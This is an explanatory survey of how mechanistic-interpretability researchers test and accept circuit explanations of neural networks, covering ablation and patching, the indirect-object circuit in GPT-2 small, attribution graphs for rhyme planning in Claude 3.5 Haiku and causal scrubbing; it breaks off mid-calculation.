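# When to Accept an Explanation of a Neural Network: Circuit Narratives and Formal Criteria

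## What is a mechanistic explanation, and what does accepting one commit us to?

A neural network computes its outputs from millions or billions of numerical parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but not the method the trained network uses to reach an answer, and they usually don't know what that method is. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work it out. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define the field as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. They take their idea of a mechanism from the philosophy of science, where it means a structure that performs a function through its parts, the operations of those parts and their organisation. Likewise, a mechanistic explanation of a network is an account of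 which internal parts produce a behaviour, what each part computes and how the parts interact.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave a well-known example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. On their account, some components detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer the next stage away from the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

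### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. A fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the computation in between. Each token first becomes a list of numbers, its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every later component adds its output. Each layer makes two additions. Attention heads bring in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single position. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out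 a rescaling step,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention heads of that layer have made their addition. Applied layer after layer, the formula makes the final state equal to the embedding plus the outputs of all the components. Any component can therefore affect any later one, directly or by way of others. A researcher can draw the whole computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges.

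A circuit is a subset of that graph's components and connections that someone claims carries out a task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. The task has to be measurable, so in this literature a behaviour means a pattern in the outputs over a chosen set of inputs, together with a number that tracks it. For the sentences about Mary and John, the number is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averages 3.56. Another common choice is the loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct token.

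### Removing a part and swapping a part

The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative to see what changes. To illustrate its variants, suppose three components have outputs $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the network returns $3a + 2b + 0.1c$. On the inputs of interest, the three outputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10. A researcher claims that only $a$ and $b$ matter.

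On an input with $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $c = 4$, the network returns 8.4. Zero ablation sets $c$ to 0 and gives 8.0. Mean ablation sets $c$ to its average, 5, and gives 8.5. Resampling ablation takes the value of $c$ from another, randomly chosen input, and if that value is 9, the result is 8.9. Such a swap can change the output by at most 1, on a scale from 0 to 51, whereas swapping $a$ from 2 to 9 changes it by 21. The claim is therefore nearly right, but not exactly, because $c$ does have an effect. Whether the claim passes depends on how much error someone has decided to tolerate.

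The choice of replacement also matters. Wang and colleagues avoided zero because it is arbitrary, and later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a proposal for testing explanations mechanically, instead recommends resampling, which replaces a part's value with the one it takes on a random input. People who say "this part doesn't matter" mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would work with any value in its place. Resampling tests this claim because it uses a normal value but breaks its link to the current input.

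Resampling is also a harsher test than mean ablation. In the toy case, the average squared error is 0.1 under mean ablation and 0.2 under resampling, because the swapped-in value also varies. Real circuits show the same tendency. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined the circuit of Wang and colleagues and found systematically lower scores with resampling than with mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when the experiment ablated whole components, not connections.

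Activation patching replaces the random input with a chosen one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the procedure with prompts about landmarks. The experimenter runs the network on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one component's output with the saved one, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". If it does, that component handles something that differs between the two prompts, here the landmark. Pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian version of it would instead locate the components that register the language.

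Patching works in two directions. "Noising" puts a value from an altered prompt into a normal run and shows which parts are necessary to keep the behaviour. "Denoising" puts a normal value into an altered run and shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. If the behaviour requires both of two parts, noising them one at a time finds both, because losing either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising them one at a time finds neither. If either part is enough on its own, denoising finds both and noising finds neither.

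### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit. Let $F(M)$ be the average performance of the whole network $M$, and $F(C)$ its performance when everything outside the circuit $C$ is ablated.

- Faithfulness: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the network. Their own circuit fell short by 0.46 out of 3.56 and so kept 87% of the performance.
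- Completeness: the circuit and the network stay similar when both suffer the same damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
- Minimality: no part is idle. For every part there is some set of other parts whose removal leaves a circuit in which that part makes a clear difference.

An explanation can meet one criterion and fail another. In the toy case, an explanation consisting of $a$ alone has no idle parts, but it is unfaithful, because resampling $b$ and $c$ can shift the output by as much as 21. The list $a$, $b$, $c$ is perfectly faithful and complete, but with an error tolerance of 1 it is not minimal, because we could remove $c$.

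Faithfulness without completeness is the more troublesome combination, and it arises from redundancy. Suppose the network has a fourth component $d$ that normally outputs zero but supplies the missing $3a$ whenever an ablation sets $a$ to zero. The explanation "$a$ and $b$" is as faithful as before, because $d$ contributes nothing on a normal run. If we set $a$ to zero in both the network and the explanation, the network still returns 8.4 on the earlier input because $d$ compensates, while the explanation, with $c$ and $d$ also at zero, returns 2.

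GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that normally copy the name, performance fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They added these backups to their circuit, which then did well when they removed random subsets or whole groups of heads. The number of subsets grows exponentially, so nobody can try them all, but a search for bad cases found sets for which the gap between the circuit and the full model reached 3.09, or 87% of the original performance. A reasonably faithful circuit thus failed the hardest test of completeness. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a test that takes less computation: delete the circuit and measure how well the rest of the network still does the task. Removing parts one at a time is a poor way to find backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scored methods for finding them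 in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One-at-a-time ablation scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value, while a ranking that took joint ablations into account scored between 0.94 and 0.97.

### Four things that "accepted" can mean

Someone who accepts a mechanistic explanation may be agreeing that the named parts matter, that they suffice, that each does the job described, or that the explanation will hold on new inputs. People often fail to distinguish these claims, and evidence for one can be irrelevant to another.

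**The named parts matter.** To test this, researchers ablate or noise the named parts and compare the effect with that of doing the same to a random set of the same size. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how language models of three to four billion parameters learn an arbitrary labelling of sentences from examples in the prompt. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. In Qwen3-4B, knocking out the group of heads that retrieve the label reduced the margin by 0.74 nats, while knocking out a random group did not reduce it. No single head mattered much on its own, since knocking one out reduced the margin by at most 0.14 nats.

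A part can matter to a task without being specific to it, as a calculator's battery matters to addition. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then measured how accuracy on each task changed when they ablated its own circuit or another task's. With one extraction method, ablating the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more task-specific, but they shared few neurons from one example of a task to the next.

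To test the claim that **the named parts suffice**, a researcher keeps those parts and ablates everything else. Gao and Gao found that the result depended heavily on the values used to replace the ablated parts. With averages taken over ordinary text, their circuit kept none of the margin and did no better than a random set of heads. With values from closely matched prompts, 79 heads kept about 60% of the margin, while random sets kept almost nothing. This result tests only part of the account, because they ablated heads only at the last position in the prompt and left the earlier steps intact. A larger set of 189 heads outperformed the whole network because many of the omitted heads work against the right answer, so high performance doesn't show that a circuit closely resembles the network. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and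 it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour.

**Each part does the job described.** Ablation alone cannot establish this. Suppose we explain the toy network by saying that $a$ counts the commas in a sentence. Every number above would be the same if $a$ counted full stops instead. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two. We give $a$ the value it had on an input that differs only in its commas, and check that the output changes as the explanation predicts. Gao and Gao ran a similar experiment on their claim that the network stores, at each label in the prompt, the class of the sentence before it. Replacing one example sentence with a sentence of the other class moved the answer by 2.87 nats, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and length moved it by 0.08. This is good evidence that the class affects the answer and the wording does not,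 and patching at the label positions traced most of the effect to them. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds a general theory on this requirement, in which an explanation is an intelligible algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network's low-level details.

**The account will hold on new inputs.** Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results apply only to the kind of prompts tested. If new inputs pushed $c$ in the toy network up to 500, the previously negligible term $0.1c$ would contribute as much as $a$ and $b$ together, and nothing in the earlier experiments would have indicated this. Testing on fresh examples from the same source guards against flukes in selection, but predicting what happens on a different kind of input is a much stronger test. Wang and colleagues predicted that if the network relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both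 names should cause errors. With both names repeated, the network ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%, while a control with an extra mention of the already repeated name gave 0.4%. They add that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that some heads behaved on them in ways their analysis had not covered. Gao and Gao fitted a formula for the heads' attention on prompts with twelve examples. Its predictions were correct for prompts with one example per class but failed on longer ones.

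### Judgement or a rule

Researchers disagree about how to decide whether an explanation has passed enough tests. Some offer a narrative explanation, in words and diagrams, and use judgement to weigh several lines of evidence for it. Others want a formal criterion, a rule fixed in advance that returns a score, a test result or a proved bound. Redwood Research argued for rules on the grounds that existing evaluations were ad hoc, and that checking a result required a deep understanding of both the explanation and the behaviour, which would not scale to larger models or larger teams. Its own rule swaps every internal value that an explanation implies is interchangeable and measures how much of the model's performance remains. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the claim that a circuit exists into statistical hypotheses that can fail. The argument for judgement is that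 someone applying a rule must still choose the replacement value, the tolerance and the inputs. Experiments by Gao and Gao show that the choice of replacement value alone can determine the result.

Most researchers do some of both. Wang and colleagues built their story from attention patterns and patching, then scored it on three criteria. But researchers don't agree on how much of each to use. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) found in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that most studies relied on ad hoc evaluations, and two years later Barez and colleagues were still asking for a common standard.

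## How do researchers argue for a circuit in words and diagrams?

Researchers who explain a circuit in words and diagrams usually work backwards from the output. They find the parts that directly affect the answer, work out what those parts do, and then look for the earlier parts that feed into them. Wang and colleagues built their 2022 account of a circuit in GPT-2 small this way. To their knowledge, it was the most detailed attempt at the time to reverse-engineer a complete behaviour in a transformer language model. GPT-2 small is tiny by today's standards, but researchers still try new tests on this circuit.

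### The indirect-object circuit

In the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" is the indirect object and "John" is the subject, which appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of them. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that occur twice and giving the one left over. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 attention heads, in seven classes, do roughly this.

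| Class | Heads | Claimed job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record at each position which token came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred already, and pass on where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same information by another route, through the token that followed the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
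| Name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

To trace the route, they used a variant of activation patching called path patching. Ordinary patching changes what every later component receives from a head, so it mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with effects that pass through other heads. Path patching replaces the head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but lets the change reach only one chosen target and holds every other head at its normal value. When the target was the final logits, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply reduced the network's preference for the right name.

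Wang and colleagues called these three heads the name movers. On average the heads gave 59% of their attention to "Mary", and the more attention a head gave to a name, the more it raised that name's logit (the correlation exceeded 0.81). Wang and colleagues also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so these heads seem to copy whatever name they attend to. Two other heads work the same way, except that they lower the name's logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these two might keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

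If name movers copy whatever they attend to, something must direct their attention to "Mary". A head's attention depends on its query, a vector it computes at the current position. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified the four S-inhibition heads (S for subject). Patching those heads made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the place where it first occurred. To separate the two signals, the experimenters patched in values from altered sentences that preserved one signal and scrambled or reversed the other. Let $S_{\text{pos}}$ be 1 when the position signal is normal and −1 when it is reversed, and let $S_{\text{tok}}$ be 1 for the normal name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. Then

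$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

with an average error of 7% of the normal difference. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −1.32 and the measured value was −0.99, so the network now preferred the wrong name. The formula summarises the six conditions it was fitted to and predicts nothing beyond them, but the human recipe of crossing out repeated names gave no hint that the network would rely mainly on position.

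The position signal must come from earlier heads. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first, and they do the same for repeated tokens in random sequences. Induction heads attend to the token after the first "John". Patching both groups with values from sentences with altered positions produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but not its position produced less than 8%.

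There is less evidence here than for the name movers. For lack of time, Wang and colleagues did not examine the weights to confirm that duplicate-token heads compare tokens and copy positions, and they did not investigate how the induction heads' output becomes a position signal. They also left the MLPs out of the account, although knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer left the network unable to do the task.

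Their own scores gave the circuit mixed support. It was reasonably faithful, but it failed the hardest test of completeness, a targeted search for bad cases. Every head passed the minimality test, though for some heads the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. They also scored a simpler circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backups, the negative heads and three heads with less clear-cut behaviour. This circuit was more faithful than the full one, coming within 0.1 of the network's logit difference of 3.56, while the full circuit fell short by 0.46. The full circuit did better when they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, but this advantage disappeared under the targeted search. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later reported another limit: this circuit and several automatically discovered ones agree with GPT-2 small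 on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it gets right but on only 11.4–41.7% of its errors.

### Planning a rhyme

Attention heads and individual neurons often do several unrelated jobs, which makes them awkward units for an explanation. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that uses finer units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from October 2024. For each prompt, researchers build an attribution graph in five steps.

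1. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from a large set of units called features. A penalty keeps most features at zero, and the active ones often correspond to a recognisable concept. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active at a typical token.
2. They put the features in place of the MLPs, which gives a replacement model. For the prompt under study, they add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values.
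3. They compute how strongly each active feature drives each later one. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$, where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. The edges into a feature add up to its total input.
4. They prune the graph, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.
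5. They label features by reading passages of text that activate them, and group related features into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method covered all the cases they needed.

With its error terms, the replacement model gives exactly the original outputs on the chosen prompt, but this is true by construction and so is no evidence that the two models work in the same way. Without the error terms, the largest replacement for a smaller 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The graph also cannot show why a head attended to particular tokens, because the attention patterns are fixed. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John would therefore omit the central step of the indirect-object account, in which some heads redirect the attention of others.

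In the rhyming case, Haiku received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph traced the final word back to the line break between the two lines, where features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". These features then promoted "rabbit" several tokens later. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise instead, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

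An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this account by intervening on Haiku itself. At one position at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line to wording that led up to "habit", so the planned word affected more than the ending. When they injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

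That last figure shows that Haiku can follow a plan that someone inserts, but not how often it makes one itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried.

### Does the rhyme result generalise?

*What's the plan?* (2026) points out that the original evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model. Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open models.

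In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, and it must shape the words before it. (Ameisen also worked on the Anthropic studies.) Hanna and Ameisen found simple planning that met both conditions in Qwen-3 models. On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" helped the model choose "an" over "a", and removing them reduced accuracy on the prompts that needed "an". Only the largest model they analysed in this way, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones showed little sign of building the line to lead up to it.

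*Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the rhyming word from a model's internal values. Probes at the line break clearly outperformed probes at later positions in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but not in the smaller ones. This fits the idea that planning appears as models get larger, but it is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Hanna and Ameisen reject probing as proof of planning for this reason.

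The most direct challenge is *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), which repeated the position experiment on four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Steering again worked at a single position, but that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme. Steering at the line break had no effect. When the model had a whole line to write, steering at the line break usually made the injected word the first word of the line and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin selected features by the words they promote, which could miss features that represent a plan, so a further test replaced the entire residual stream at the line break, at every layer, with values from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

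Jacopin calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation, which seems right. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the experiment on Haiku, and the open models are much smaller. Size may explain the difference, though the weak results for couplets at 14 billion parameters suggest that modest increases in size are not enough. Still, the evidence supports only the narrow claim that one production model sometimes plans a rhyme at the line break.

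### The case for narratives

A faithfulness score gives one number for a whole circuit. The argument for the name movers draws on attention patterns, a calculation from the weights, and interventions, any of which could have contradicted it. If the heads had attended to "Mary" but written something unrelated, the label "name mover" would have been wrong, whatever the circuit's score. The evidence is not fully independent, because what a head writes in practice depends on the same weights as the calculation. But path patching separately tests whether the head affects the answer at all.

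A good narrative also predicts the results of new experiments. Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their graph included an intermediate step for Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. If the model uses the Texas step to find the capital, replacing Texas with California in that step should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did. The weaker claim that certain features affect the output would have predicted some change, but not that particular word.

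Open-ended investigation can also find mechanisms that researchers would miss if they only scored existing hypotheses. The rhyme plan contradicted its discoverers' expectations, and Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers because they were surprised that the network still worked without its main copying heads.

Finally, people can act on an account in words. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify professions from text. Gender perfectly predicted the right answer in this text, so performance on it could not show whether the classifier relied on gender or profession. A person then read descriptions of the features involved and removed the ones irrelevant to the task, and the classifier generalised better. The method required labels that a person could understand but not a complete account of the classifier, so its success supports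 little beyond the labels of the removed features.

Defenders often compare this work to biology. Lindsey and colleagues argue that their method, like a microscope, is best judged by the discoveries it makes possible. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares mechanistic interpretability to biology, alongside a more mathematical "physics" of how networks learn. The comparison is a fair defence of doing descriptive research, but it gives no reason to believe any particular description, and biologists also use controls.

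### Objections and replies

Critics object that researchers publish the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", but defend them as existence proofs, since one solid case is enough to show that a mechanism can occur. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show what models usually do. It also depends on the case being sound, which is harder to judge when readers don't see the failures. Replication helps with this, and Neuronpedia, a platform for sharing interpretability results, has published replications and extensions of the graph method by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

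A label can also match the examples a researcher has read and still be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found such a mistake when studying addition, where they could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From example texts alone, they had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". The plot showed that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Most concepts can't be plotted this completely, so similar mistakes would be hard to notice.

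The same study shows that a tempting explanation can fit one result and fail on another. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36+59, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues reported both results and warned readers against this kind of numerology. Fluent explanations have also become easy to produce. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the indirect-object circuit, which names heads and their roles but wrongly credits the original work to Anthropic.

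In defence of the labels, interventions can expose a bad one, and Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, which rules out relabelling a feature to suit the result. But Ameisen and colleagues concede that their interventions are coarse, because they usually change a whole group of features and check whether the effects go in the expected direction. A label that is only roughly right can pass such a test. Automation has not removed the difficulty. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose and test explanations of circuit components, and concluded that reliable validation was still the main obstacle.

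Compensation makes narratives harder to refute. If removing a part changes nothing, a researcher can say either that the part is unimportant or that a backup took over, and the second answer can be used to defend almost any narrative. Wang and colleagues gave others a way to check their claim of a backup by repeating path patching after the knockout, identifying the heads that had taken over and examining what those heads did. Their results also showed that the label was too simple, because only four of the eight backup heads closely resembled name movers and one mainly copied the wrong name. The suggested cause of the compensation, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, remained a hypothesis.

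Researchers also make many choices after seeing the data. Wang and colleagues chose their eight backup heads with a cut-off they called arbitrary. Marks and colleagues adjusted a threshold until their circuits were small enough to label by hand, and the circuits they interpreted in detail had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 is perfect. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried interventions at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. Such choices can greatly change the result. In one of Jacopin's experiments, replacing a single injected feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold.

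Defenders reply that some of these choices are harmless and that larger measurements can check the rest. Wang and colleagues report that the exact selection of backup heads did not significantly affect the circuit's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 across many pairs. This is better evidence than a handful of chosen interventions, because nobody picked the pairs to fit an explanation. However, it supports short chains more than long ones, because the responses of the replacement model and the original differ more as a change passes through more layers.

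*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes keeping the narrative but checking it against written guidelines. Its checklist includes tests on held-out data, comparisons with null models, and evidence that the result is stable across random seeds. When the checklist was applied to a toy explanation of the indirect-object task, the causal evidence passed, but there was no analysis of stability. Such an audit shows which tests are missing, but readers still have to judge what result on each test is good enough.

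## How does causal scrubbing turn an explanation into a score?

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, derives tests from the explanation itself, whereas a checklist leaves researchers to design any missing tests. A researcher states which differences between inputs matter to each part of the network. A program then randomises everything else and scores the explanation by how much of the network's performance remains. Unlike ordinary ablation, this also tests the explanation's claims about what each part computes.

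### The three parts of a hypothesis

The behaviour under study is a function $f$ that returns a number for each input in a dataset $D$. Usually the number is the loss, so $f$ includes the network, the correct label and the penalty for a wrong answer. The aim is to explain the average of $f$ over $D$. A hypothesis is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a graph of the network's own computation. Researchers may split or regroup components, as long as $G$ gives the same result as $f$ on every input in $D$.
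- $I$ is the interpretation graph. Its nodes compute features that people can understand, such as "is the first number above 3?"
- $c$ maps each node of $I$ to a node of $G$. Different nodes of $I$ must go to different nodes of $G$, and every arrow in $I$ needs a matching arrow in $G$.

Any part of $G$ that is not paired with a node in $I$ counts as irrelevant to the behaviour. The map pairs nodes without specifying how a component encodes its feature, so causal scrubbing tests a fairly weak claim, that two inputs with the same value at a node of $I$ are interchangeable at the paired node of $G$. A component that detects "above 3" and one that detects "not above 3" would satisfy this claim equally well, because both sort the inputs into the same two groups.

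### Which values may be swapped

Redwood illustrates the method with a small network that receives three numbers and a label. Components A, B and C feed into D, which determines the loss. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and that C and the third number play no role.

In the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both first numbers are above 3, so A's value on one input may replace its value on the other. B's values are not interchangeable, because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. D's values can be swapped, because the answer to "is at least one above 3?" is yes for both inputs. C may take its value from any input.

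The algorithm makes all these kinds of replacement in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards.

1. Draw a reference input at random and keep its label for computing the loss.
2. For each important component that feeds the current one, draw a new input that has the same value as the current input at the paired node of $I$.
3. Treat that new input as the current one, and repeat step 2 for the components further back.
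4. For the unimportant components that feed the current one, draw one random input and use their values on it.
5. Compute every component from the values assembled in this way.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7). One run might go as follows.

| Component | Inputs that may supply its value | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | Any with a number above 3 in the first two places, like the reference input | (1, 9, 2) |
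| A | Any whose first number is not above 3, like the input drawn for D | (2, 7, 5) |
| B | Any whose second number is above 3, like the input drawn for D | (0, 4, 8) |
| C | Any | (9, 9, 1) |

One step further back, A receives the first number, 2, but takes the second and third numbers from another random input because, according to the explanation, they don't matter to A. B's inputs are chosen the same way.

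In the reference input both numbers were above 3, but in the assembled run only the second is. This swap is allowed because, under the hypothesis, "one" and "both" count as the same answer. If the network works that way, D still gives a confident yes and the loss hardly changes. If D is more confident when both numbers are above 3, or if it uses C, the loss goes up.

The average of $f$ over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation, which Redwood compares with the ordinary average. If a component can affect the output by several routes, the algorithm draws separate inputs for each route, so the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Buck Shlegeris, who co-developed the method, later considered whether a simpler one would have been enough. He concluded that giving a whole explanation a single score requires applying every permitted swap at once.

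### Why not use zeros or averages?

Redwood resamples mainly because "this part doesn't matter" normally means "this part carries no relevant information". Replacing a component's output with zero or an average can also mislead. If the outputs always lie on a circle, for example, their average is the centre, a value that later components never received in training, so the response of those components is arbitrary. Suppose that response makes the model's numerical predictions larger. Mean ablation will then make the component look important on examples where the predictions were already too high, and removing it will seem to help where they were too low. Neither result is evidence about the information the component carries.

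Setting a part to zero can also activate a backup, like component $d$ in the earlier toy network, which makes the part look irrelevant. Resampling gives the part a normal-looking but wrong value, so the backup stays inactive and performance falls.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), an ablation study of an image model, credits causal scrubbing with making resampling a common alternative to mean ablation. But many researchers find the full test too hard to pass. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes circuits in networks trained to have few connections, which should make the networks unusually easy to explain, but the circuits were not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing. Even when the researchers left out the swaps between supposedly equivalent values, the test was much harder to satisfy than mean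 ablation, so they used mean ablation instead. They argued that this was unlikely to make their circuits look better than they were, and checked that ablating the parts they called relevant destroyed performance.

### Scoring a parenthesis checker

Redwood turns the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}.$$

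Here $L_{\text{network}}$ is the loss of the intact network, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss after its outputs are shuffled among the inputs. A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if scrubbing raises the loss as much as shuffling does. Scores outside this range are possible.

The main test case was a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced, as "(())" is and "())(" is not. A string is balanced if it passes two checks. It must contain equally many opening and closing parentheses, and, reading from the right, the opening ones must never outnumber the closing ones. Redwood had already studied the network informally and believed that it carried out roughly these checks. The team stated its account as three claims:

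- Claim 1: two attention heads report whether the counts are equal and the string starts with an opening parenthesis. A third head reports the result of the right-to-left check.
- Claim 2: the first two heads get their information from an earlier head, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses and writes it along one particular direction in the residual stream.
- Claim 3: the third head combines separate results of the right-to-left check from every position in the string.

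The intact network had a loss of 0.0003 on random strings, and shuffling its answers raised the loss to 4.30. Each extra 0.043 of loss therefore lowers a hypothesis's score by about one percentage point.

| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

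The score falls as the account becomes more specific, because a more specific account allows more swaps. The full version combines up to 51 different inputs in one run, 42 of them feeding the third head. That head checks for a failure at any position, so one slightly wrong value can make it reject a balanced string. The errors also accumulate. The losses for the two middle rows add up to 1.21, almost exactly the loss for all three claims together.

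The score helped the team revise the account. Their first version of claim 1 left out the condition that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and it recovered 88%. Adding the condition raised this to 93%. But the 88% alone didn't show that a condition was missing, since the table also lists 88% for a version that includes it. The two conditions usually agree, and confusing features that usually agree barely lowers the score.

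### Worse than a constant guess

Of the random strings, 26% were balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of

$$-(0.26 \ln 0.26 + 0.74 \ln 0.74) = 0.573.$$

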